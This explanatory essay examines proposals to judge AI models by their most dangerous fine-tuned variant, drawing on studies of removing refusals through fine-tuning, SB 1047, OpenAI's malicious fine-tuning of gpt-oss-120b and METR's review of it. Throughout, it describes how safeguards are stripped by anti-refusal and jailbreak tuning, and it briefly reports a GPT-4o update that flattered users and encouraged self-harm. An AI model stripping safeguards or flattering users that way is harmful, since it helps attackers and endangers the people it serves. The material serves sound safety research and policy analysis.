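# Objections to judging AI models by their worst fine-tuned variants

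## What it means to judge a model by its worst fine-tuned variant

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on a very large body of data. Developers then train the model further to make it useful and well behaved. Part of this is refusal training, in which the model receives requests for help with, say, a weapon or malware and is rewarded for declining. Refusal training changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of that knowledge.

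Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. A fine-tuned variant of a released model is any model that someone produces by fine-tuning it. Most fine-tuning is routine and useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages as typical purposes. Fine-tuning also costs far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading model from scratch.

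Who can fine-tune a model depends on how the developer offers it. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers but may still sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads training data, the provider runs the training, and the customer can use the resulting variant without holding a copy of it. This difference matters because refusal training is only one safeguard against misuse. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can also filter requests and answers, monitor use, and control accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards.

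Some researchers, developers and lawmakers think assessors should judge an AI model by the most dangerous variant that a specified user could make from it, rather than by the version the developer releases. This rule is the worst-variant standard.

### Why the released version can mislead

Counting how often a model refuses harmful requests doesn't measure what it could do if someone removed the refusals. Two models might both refuse every question about growing a dangerous pathogen, even though one could have answered well and the other knows almost nothing about pathogens. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of tests on its own gpt-oss models, calls this the "one key flaw" of ordinary pre-release testing. The paper also distinguishes anti-refusal training, which makes a model comply with requests it was trained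 to refuse, from training that adds dangerous ability. A determined attacker may well do both.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models on ten harmful examples each. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's hosted service for less than 20 cents, and the other was Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave each model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama.

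Both models are long out of date, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI of their results before publication so that the company could improve its protections. The numbers also need care because the grade records only whether an answer breaks a usage policy, not whether a person could do anything with it. A 2023 model that agrees to help with a weapon may be of very little help. The experiment established that the models' refusals were easy to remove. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by several members of the same team, similarly says that the ten examples only uncovered behaviour that was already there and taught the models no new misdeeds.

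Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no one intends it to. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama on a popular and harmless set of instructions, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on two small open-weight models with two harmless datasets, and found that compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every case.

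Developers have apparently not fixed this since. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. They kept the most harmful result for each model, provided that its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had dropped by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model assists with harmful requests, all 21 ended above 0.74, including five with defences designed to make their safeguards harder to defeat. The main comparison covered models of at most 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards, so it provides evidence about how well refusals hold but hardly any about how much damage the variants could do.

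In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from a review of the field that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that defences can at most make this burdensome. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, accepts the same point and cites the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 conclusion that techniques against tampering remain insufficient.

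*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the safety organization FAR.AI and university co-authors, gives the strongest statement of what this standard implies. It reports that fine-tuning could turn the most capable models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for customization into variants that gave substantial help with nearly any harmful request. Until someone invents tamper-resistant safeguards, the researchers write, companies and policymakers should assume that a developer who lets users fine-tune a model is "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", which is equally capable and will serve any malicious purpose. They want developers to show, before release, that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

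The image of a twin is more exact than it looks. The twin is only as capable as the original, so a weak model has a weak twin. But the image understates the worry when an attacker adds dangerous ability through further training, because the result is worse than a twin. It also goes further than the evidence, because it doesn't distinguish a twin that runs on the provider's servers and is monitored there from one on a stranger's hard disk.

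### The standard stated exactly

The rule needs a few symbols, mainly because people who argue about it often mean different quantities. Let M be the released model. Let a be the user's access route, which can be ordinary use only, hosted fine-tuning, or downloadable weights. Let B be the user's resources, meaning money, computing power, data and skill. Then V(M, a, B) is the set of all variants that a user with access route a and resources B can make from M.

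Each variant v in that set has some level of dangerous capability, D(v), in a given field such as biology or hacking. D(v) stands for what a person can actually get out of the variant, so a variant that knows a great deal and refuses to share it has a low D. The model's score is the highest value in the set:

S(M, a, B) = the maximum of D(v) over all v in V(M, a, B)

The model fails if S(M, a, B) reaches a threshold T. In practice, T is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, as Wallace and colleagues summarize it, a model is at the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

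Suppose D runs from 0 to 100 and T is 60. Model X has a lot of dangerous knowledge but excellent refusals, so the released version scores 5. Its highest-scoring variant, with the refusals removed, scores 70, so Model X fails. Model Y has poor refusals but little dangerous knowledge. Its released version scores 25 and its highest-scoring variant scores 35, so Model Y passes, even though a test that counted refusals would have ranked it far below Model X.

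The set V always includes the unmodified model M, because a user may choose not to change it, so the score can never be lower than M's. More resources can only enlarge the set, so the score never falls as B grows. If a provider offers no fine-tuning, V contains only M, and the standard is the same as an ordinary test of the released model. Hosted fine-tuning makes the set larger, but the provider chooses the training method and can reject training data, which excludes some variants. Downloadable weights give the largest set. If a closed model's weights were stolen, its set would immediately become as large as if they were downloadable, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

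The standard can't be applied until someone chooses B. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Assuming a different attacker may change the score even if the model stays the same. Much of the apparent disagreement about the standard is about what B should be.

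The definition also leaves out whatever the provider does once a variant exists, such as monitoring how the customer uses it or shutting it down, because D is a property of the variant. One of the main objections depends on this omission. The provider's screening of training data can still affect the score, because it prevents some variants from being created.

Testers cannot compute S directly because they cannot build every possible variant. The worst variant they do build gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than a hundred scientists and officials met to discuss, lists predicting worst-case risks among the persistent weaknesses of current testing methods.

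Testing can also overstate a model's worst case because scores are noisy, though the literature on worst cases mentions this error less often than the opposite one. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues observed, the same model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending only on the random numbers used in training and sampling. A tester who takes the highest of many noisy scores will tend to pick one that is high partly by chance. Repeating the measurement on the variant that came out worst can correct for this, and a maximum reported without repeats deserves some suspicion.

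The closest published measure to this formula is the summary score of Hossain and colleagues, which is also a maximum over variants. Their work shows why D has to measure ability and not just willingness. When they stopped requiring variants to keep their general competence, some of the variants that looked most harmful were so damaged that they might have been of no practical use to an attacker.

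### A measurement, a release rule and a legal test

People put the standard to three uses, and they are easy to run together.

Used as a measurement, the standard requires an assessor only to estimate S and report it, and nobody has to act on the result. Casper and colleagues defend it in this form, arguing that tests on tampered versions are necessary for assessing the real-world risk of open-weight models because many people are in a position to tamper with them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise calls for tests of a "reasonable range" of the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make, and some developers' safety policies provide for testing models without their safeguards. Practice lags well behind. When they wrote, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests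 from before release.

As a release rule, the standard says a developer should not offer a model by a given access route if S reaches T for that route. This demands much more than measuring S, because a release decision normally also considers the model's benefits, the alternatives already on the market, and how likely anyone is to build the worst variant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not go as far as this rule. It says that developers should not release open weights without additional testing that accounts for malicious fine-tuning, but it does not specify how much the result should count in the decision.

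In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose more conservative triggers for open-weight models. They reason that safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk of a closed model. In the notation above, they lower T, whereas the standard raises S. Either adjustment is defensible, but a developer that makes both should check that it has not counted the loss of the same refusals twice.

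As a legal test, the standard would determine what a developer must do by law, or what it is held responsible for afterwards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was a step toward such a test because it would have extended developers' duties to certain modified copies of their models. A legal test also raises the question of whether creating the worst variant counts as the act of the developer or of whoever modified the model, which no test result can settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

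The release rule and the legal test both need a usable measurement, so an objection showing that nobody can meaningfully estimate S would defeat all three. But an objection to the rule or the test need not be an objection to measuring S. A law based on S could be unjust even if S is worth measuring, and a developer who considers the measurement indispensable may still release a model that scores badly because ten equally dangerous ones are already available for download. Critics of "the standard" usually mean the rule or the law, while its defenders often respond by defending the measurement.

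### The argument in premises

Proponents rarely set out their reasoning step by step. Put together from the works above, it comes to this:

1. Users can make variants of the model.
2. Refusals do not reliably survive fine-tuning.
3. Some users will want a harmful variant.
4. The provider cannot reliably tell who those users are, or stop them.
5. Nobody can undo severe harm.
6. So assessors should judge the model by its most dangerous variant.

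Premise 1 is true of every open-weight model and every model with hosted fine-tuning, and no critic denies it. Critics who complain that the standard penalizes providers for offering customization accept the premise but object to what follows from it. The premise is false of a provider that lets nobody fine-tune its models, so that provider faces an easier test, and a company can improve its score by withdrawing fine-tuning that its customers value.

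Premise 2 has the best evidence, most of it from the studies above, but it needs qualifying for things a model never learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some useful ability. The objection that the standard makes every model look maximally dangerous rests on an inference from this premise, that if refusals always fail, every model fails. But in the invented example, Model Y lost its refusals and still passed. Testing is needed to find out whether real models resemble X or Y.

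Premise 3, that some users will want a harmful variant, clearly holds for harms that one person can commit with a computer. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. These examples are much weaker evidence about mass-casualty weapons, because few people want to cause that harm and they need more than a model to do it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concedes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not occurred, and warns against mistaking this for evidence of safety. That warning goes slightly too far, because years without a catastrophe are some evidence about how often people attempt one and succeed, though they are weak evidence about models much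 more capable than those available in most of those years. Critics who want to count likely or added harm, and not merely possible harm, question premise 3 by asking how many such users there are and what the variant gives them that they could not get elsewhere.

Premise 4 holds to very different degrees for the two kinds of access. Developers of open-weight models cannot see who fine-tunes their models or for what purpose. They also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI, as Casper and colleagues recount, went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when an update turned out in April 2025 to flatter users and encourage self-harm. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which rules out most people, but that a single harmful variant can spread to many users. The relevant B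 may therefore belong to the best-equipped person willing to upload the result, not to the typical attacker.

A provider of hosted fine-tuning sees the training data, knows the customer's account and keeps the variant on its own machines. Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that hosted fine-tuning brings closed models much closer to open ones in risk, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the same fact to argue that restrictions on open weights miss the underlying weakness. Both are right that refusals can fail whether fine-tuning is hosted or done on open weights. But neither shows that a provider can do nothing once refusals have failed. The objection from monitoring and revocation (withdrawing a variant or a customer's access to it) challenges premise 4 on this point.

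Premise 5 could mean that the harm is irreversible, as deaths are, or that the release is. *Beyond the Binary* means the release when it says that open-weight models have "no undo button". With hosted models, the harm can be irreversible even though the release is not. A provider can withdraw a variant within minutes of noticing a problem, but that is too late if the customer has already obtained what an attack requires. Irreversible release belongs with premise 4, as another reason why the provider cannot stop a harmful user. Premise 5 needs irreversible harm, which applies to both hosted and open-weight models.

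As they stand, the five premises do not entail the conclusion. They show that the worst variant matters, but not that it alone should decide the verdict or that the developer should answer for it. Someone could accept all five premises and still raise two objections to this inference. The first is that the attacker who made the worst variant is responsible for it, which counts mainly against the legal test. The second is that assessors learn more from several variants, including those that ordinary users make, than from the worst one.

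Proponents can repair the step by tying T to sufficiently severe harm. If T marks a level at which one misuse could kill thousands of people, a single variant above it is enough to condemn a release, almost regardless of how many harmless variants exist. If T marks the ability to write persuasive fraudulent emails, this reasoning is much less convincing, because such harms are smaller, more common and partly reparable. A developer can sensibly weigh how often they occur against the model's benefits.

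## Does the standard treat every model as maximally dangerous?

One objection to the worst-variant standard is that no model could pass it. With enough further training, a user could make any model dangerous, so every model would fail and an assessor would learn nothing about which ones to worry about. This objection applied most clearly to an early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.

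### The March 2024 clause

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March draft, describes a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models of similar performance. Before training one, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if someone could use it to cause, for instance, mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model covered by the bill.

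Under a further clause, a capability counted even if it "would not manifest but for fine tuning and posttraining modifications" by outside experts who were trying to demonstrate it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version of 16 April, kept this clause, though it renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It also defined posttraining modifications as changes to a model's capabilities "by any means", including additional training, new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. The clause thus specified the skill and purpose of the people modifying the model but set no limit on their money, computing power, data or time (B in the standard's notation).

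The AI Alliance objected to this clause in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The Alliance is an association of companies and universities, including IBM and Meta, that promotes open AI development. It argued that because fine-tuning and other modifications "could introduce almost anything to the model", the requirement would be nearly impossible to meet, and few models, if any, would qualify for the exemption.

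According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it protected the weights against theft, kept the ability to shut the model down, and followed a written safety protocol. The bill forbade release only if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model, or a model derived from it, to cause one of the listed harms. So the draft required precautions for a model that failed the test, which is much milder than treating it as maximally dangerous.

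The AI Alliance pointed out that developers of open-weight models lose control of a model once other people download it, and asked how they could ever comply with a duty to shut down the model and all its derivatives. An exemption would have spared them that duty, so it mattered a great deal to them whether any model could qualify for one.

The April text let developers claim the exemption for some models without testing variants. A model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, compared with either a model that already had the exemption or a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". This route only makes sense if the variants of a weak model are also weak, which contradicts the AI Alliance's "almost anything". It would have been of little use to a developer building a model more capable than all existing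 ones, because there would be no stronger model to compare it with.

### With and without a limit on the user's resources

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the resources the standard assumes a user has. In the unlimited version, the assessor imagines a user who can spend whatever it takes. In the limited version, the assessor specifies a budget, a level of skill and a supply of data, and considers the worst variant that a user with those resources could make.

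The objection is correct if the standard sets no limit on the user's resources. Someone with enough computing power can keep training a model until almost nothing of the original is left, which amounts to building a new one. Let W(B) be the danger score of the worst model that a user with resources B could build from scratch. As B grows, the head start that M provides matters less, and S(M, a, B) approaches W(B) for any downloadable model that is large enough. W(B) doesn't depend on M, so the score increasingly reflects the user's resources rather than the model being assessed.

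In the earlier invented example, the threshold T is 60, and with their refusals removed, Model X scores 70 and Model Y scores 35. Suppose a user with $5 million for further training can raise X to 73 and Y to 40. At that budget, X fails the standard and Y passes. Suppose also that a user with $500 million, enough to build a leading model from scratch, can raise both to 80. At that budget, both models fail with the same score, and a file of random numbers would fail too, because the user could train it up to 80 as well.

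This suggests that the assessor should choose B so that W(B) is below T, meaning the user could not reach the dangerous level without the model under test. If a variant made by that user crosses the threshold, the model must have contributed something. If W(B) is already above T, every model fails, and the AI Alliance is right.

B also has a lower bound. An assessor who assumes a user with no money and no skill will pass nearly every model. People already strip the refusals from popular open-weight models and share the results, so a B too small to cover that is unrealistic. These bounds still leave plenty of room for disagreement, and a developer who picks its own B has an incentive to pick a low one. The upper bound also falls as computing gets cheaper, because W(B) rises for any fixed sum of money. Every model may fail at a budget that gave a meaningful test some years earlier.

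California's legislators eventually wrote a ceiling of this sort into the bill. One later amendment, reproduced in the blog post *sb 1047 is weakened*, stopped counting a model as a derivative of the original once its fine-tuning had used more than 25% of the original's training compute. The version summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024) instead treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but even an arbitrary limit answers the complaint that every model must fail the test. That complaint was a good reason to amend the clause, but not to give up on testing variants.

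Testing that covers every kind of modification can bring back the unlimited version of the standard. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and they want it to cover the full range of changes someone could make to the weights, including merging the model with another and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). This breadth is reasonable because a developer can't choose the attacker's method. But merging and distillation can bring in ability from the other model, so the score partly reflects how dangerous that model is. An assessor can cover every method while still capping the attacker's resources, and should probably also state which other models the attacker may use.

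### Released ability and added ability

"Almost anything" also runs together the removal of refusals and the training in of new ability. For a user who is able to remove the refusals, the score splits into two parts:

S(M, a, B) = K(M) + G(M, a, B)

K(M) is the released ability, the model's danger score once its refusals are gone. G(M, a, B) is the added ability, the further increase from the user training the model in a dangerous field. For Model Y, K is 35, and G is 5 for the user with $5 million.

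K differs a lot between models. The evidence that refusals fail under fine-tuning supports the claim that K is what matters, but not the claim that K is always high. Even Murphy and colleagues, who described an "evil twin", wrote that the twin would serve any malicious purpose "within its capabilities".

So the AI Alliance's complaint must be about G. A little fine-tuning can give a model almost any tone, persona or degree of compliance, but teaching it a difficult skill takes more. Someone has to find or write training material that contains the skill, and someone has to be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their biology data required more expertise than a novice is likely to have. This helps the defender, because the novices who would gain most from a dangerous model are the least able to train one. But one expert could do the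 training and publish the weights for novices to use.

The split is harder to make in practice, because one round of training can remove refusals and add skill at the same time. A model that learns to search the web also gains access to knowledge that was never in its weights. And the definitions don't guarantee that G stays small for a user with a few million dollars, which was only an assumption behind the invented numbers. To find out whether it holds, someone has to try to make a real model as dangerous as possible.

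### OpenAI's attempt to build the worst gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI did this in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues call the procedure malicious fine-tuning, or MFT. They applied it to biology and cybersecurity, two of the three fields that OpenAI tracks under its policy on severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they judged that the model was far below the threshold and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change this.

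The researchers imagined an attacker who has expertise, a seven-figure computing budget, good training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data, but who cannot build a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few outsiders could match.

On money alone, it is a close call whether this attacker meets the condition that W(B) stay below T. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would be $4.2 million, itself a seven-figure sum, although it leaves out data, staff and failed experiments. So this attacker differs from someone who could train a comparable model from scratch mainly in the assumed lack of expertise, not the lack of money. The condition probably still holds, because if gpt-oss-120b was below the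 threshold even after MFT, as OpenAI concluded, then an attacker who could only just build its equal would have been below it too.

The researchers began with anti-refusal training, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without harming the model's general ability. They then tried to add dangerous abilities, using a separate version of the model for each field. They trained the biology version on specialist data and on using a web browser. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 challenges like those in hacking competitions, where contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve hidden text.

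The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. For biology they used four internal tests:

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Accuracy on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Above the approximate expert score of 20% |
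| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people outside the field rarely have | One point higher | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the expert consensus (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |

The single point in gpt-oss's favour is weak evidence. For the model card, OpenAI tested the final release instead of a near-final version, and o3 also came out ahead on tacit knowledge, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), so it is fairer to call that test a tie. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

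The results on the long-form questions are the best argument for testing variants at all. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after MFT it scored above the experts, who had doctorates. An assessor who tested only the released version would have missed this ability. Nearly all of the jump must be ability that the refusals had hidden, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser.

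Adding ability was much harder. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in lab procedures, so the researchers made extra training data for that task, but the model still fell short of the experts. They also checked whether OpenAI had lowered gpt-oss's biological ability by filtering its original training data, which roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues think this may mean that an attacker would gain little by putting the material back. But they also list restoring filtered documents as something that could produce further gains, so they evidently regard the question as open.

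In cybersecurity, MFT achieved very little. The score on professional-level competition challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. Without hints, every model scored 0% on OpenAI's five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. The researchers expected that a human professional could solve all five.

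Their explanation fits the split between K and G quite well. The original model had never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to release. The browser didn't help either, since the fine-tuned model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too early on a promising approach, which training on a few hundred more hacking challenges doesn't fix. The researchers tried other ways of improving the score, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

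OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field even after this training. Wallace and colleagues report that the findings contributed to the decision to release the weights, which OpenAI did on 5 August 2025. OpenAI released the original model after testing the worst variants it could build, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model can pass such a test because fine-tuning can put almost anything into any model.

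### What METR checked

OpenAI had a strong interest in getting this result, so it matters who checked it. Three outside parties reviewed the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and has published its own account of the review.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI reports adopting nine of the 17, while the entries in METR's table add up to eight. METR counted five of the urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI made some substantial changes, such as adding training data closer to ProtocolQA and fixing faults in an earlier version of that test that had made models look better than they were.

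The review was deliberately narrow. Nobody asked METR to judge whether OpenAI should release the weights, and METR could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. The preliminary results and transcripts that METR saw at the start came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, not from gpt-oss-120b. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that this process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

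OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation that matters most here, METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning that it fixed them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR had a particular reason to ask because, by its account, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all except ProtocolQA, so the verdict on a model might depend on a single test. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it imperfectly captures real laboratory problems. OpenAI declined, saying this would leave a major gap.

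METR also drew attention to the limit on B, giving the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case. The start-up has no bad intentions and more resources than the assumed attacker, and someone else could later misuse its model with very few resources. Limiting B leaves out such cases, some of them plausible, but the test would be useless without a limit. A developer could handle these cases by repeating the assessment when a much stronger derivative appears, though it could not recall the original model.

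### What the study may have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge ways in which they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and patchy, with, for instance, no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools, while other researchers have improved performance with setups in which a model keeps notes on its progress and delegates parts of a task to copies of itself. All of these limitations make the measured maximum lower than the true one.

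Most of the tests also measured danger only indirectly. They used harmless questions about steps that tend to hold people back, and nobody checked whether a person with the fine-tuned model could produce a weapon. A high score might therefore overstate the danger if the real obstacles are in hands-on work that no written test measures. A low score is more reassuring, at least in cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues consider poor performance strong evidence that a model lacks skills needed to carry out attacks on its own.

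OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and found that it was generally the most capable in biology, by small margins. But OpenAI did not put the rivals through MFT, so their worst variants are probably more capable than the versions it tested. It made the comparison to estimate the marginal risk of the release, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Because the study provides a worst-case score for only one open-weight model, it cannot show how much such scores vary between models, or whether the standard can tell models apart.

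### Whether a single pass shows that the standard discriminates

The AI Alliance claimed that passing would be nearly impossible, but one credible pass is enough to refute that. It is harder to show that the standard distinguishes between models. A useful test has to pass some and fail others, using a threshold that the tester cannot change afterwards.

The gpt-oss result is weak evidence on this point because OpenAI's threshold is secret, and pre-registering a threshold helps only if someone outside the company can see it. A pass was certain if the threshold was so high that any open-weight model of 2025 would have passed, and less likely if it was strict, so the pass is slight evidence that the threshold was lenient.

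Some evidence suggests that the standard does not treat every model as equally dangerous. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product it launched shortly before gpt-oss, as High in biology, so at least one model of that time could reach the company's threshold. This isn't a clean example of the worst-variant standard, because ChatGPT Agent was not an open-weight model and OpenAI released it anyway, with additional safeguards. But it suggests that an open-weight model with the same abilities would have failed the test that gpt-oss-120b passed. The scores of the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b versions also varied by task. The version fine-tuned for biology scored above experts on written questions about biological threats but below them at correcting lab procedures, and the separate version fine-tuned for cybersecurity scored zero on the cyber ranges without hints. If malicious fine-tuning (MFT)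 could add almost any ability, these gaps would not have remained after a serious attempt to close them.

No developer seems to have announced in 2026 that it held back or restricted a model because a fine-tuned variant scored too high. In the closest case, Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its Inkling models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company assessed the models and sets out a policy of choosing "the most open option the evidence supports".

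The lack of known failures has several possible explanations. Few developers run such tests, and one that shelved a model over a bad result would have little reason to publicize it. Open-weight models may also not have been dangerous enough to fail. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in August 2025, but it becomes less safe to assume as the models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability.

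If they were right, the standard could one day fail every leading open-weight model while working exactly as intended, so a run of failures would not by itself show that the test was broken. If weak models still passed under the same budget, the failures would reflect real danger in the strong ones. If weak models failed too, the assessors had set B too high, and the AI Alliance's old complaint would apply. Outsiders could check this only if developers published the threshold and the assumed attacker in advance and put several models of different strength through the same training. OpenAI published its assumed attacker but not its threshold, and it put only one open-weight model through the full process.

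## Possible harm, likely harm and added harm

Testers can estimate how capable a model's worst variant would be of causing harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but critics of the worst-variant standard object that this capability is not the same as risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A variant might be able to help someone build a weapon and still never hurt anyone, because nobody who wants a weapon uses it, or because the people who use it fail in the laboratory. Other users might succeed with it but would have succeeded anyway.

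Let N be the number of people who attempt a certain harm each year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm that one success does. The expected harm per year is then

R = N × p × H

The score S(M, a, B) measures how much help an attacker could get from the model, so it is evidence about p. It is not evidence about N, and it doesn't show how high p would have been without the model.

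Ranking models by the scores of their worst fine-tuned variants can put them in the wrong order of likely harm. Making sexual images of real people without their consent takes little ability, but many people want to do it, so a model with a low score can do a lot of harm. A model that could help with a biological weapon would score much higher, but very few people want one. The harm from an attack would be so large that the risk may be serious anyway, though the score alone can't establish this.

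As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack. Each has a 0.15% chance of success with existing tools and a 0.20% chance with the worst variant of a new model.

| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| With existing tools | 0.15% | 0.15 |
| With the new variant | 0.20% | 0.20 |
| Added by the release | 0.05 percentage points | 0.05 |

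Attackers succeed about 0.20 times a year with the variant and would succeed about 0.15 times a year without it. The release's marginal risk is the difference, 0.05 successes a year, or one every twenty years. An assessor who blames the model for all 0.20 successes a year overstates its contribution fourfold. The marginal risk may still be too high, because if one success would kill 10,000 people, 0.05 successes a year means 500 expected deaths a year.

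The example assumes that the release doesn't change how many people try, and that everyone who tries uses the new variant. If easy access to the variant leads another 50 people to try, there are 150 attempts and 0.30 expected successes, so the release adds 0.15, three times as much as in the example. If only 20 of the original 100 use the variant, it adds 0.01. A comparison of success rates misses both effects. Reliable figures for N are also hard to get when the harm is rare.

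### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure for assessing open-weight models, partly borrowed from computer security. The paper applied the procedure to two cases, one of them the making of sexual images of real people without their consent.

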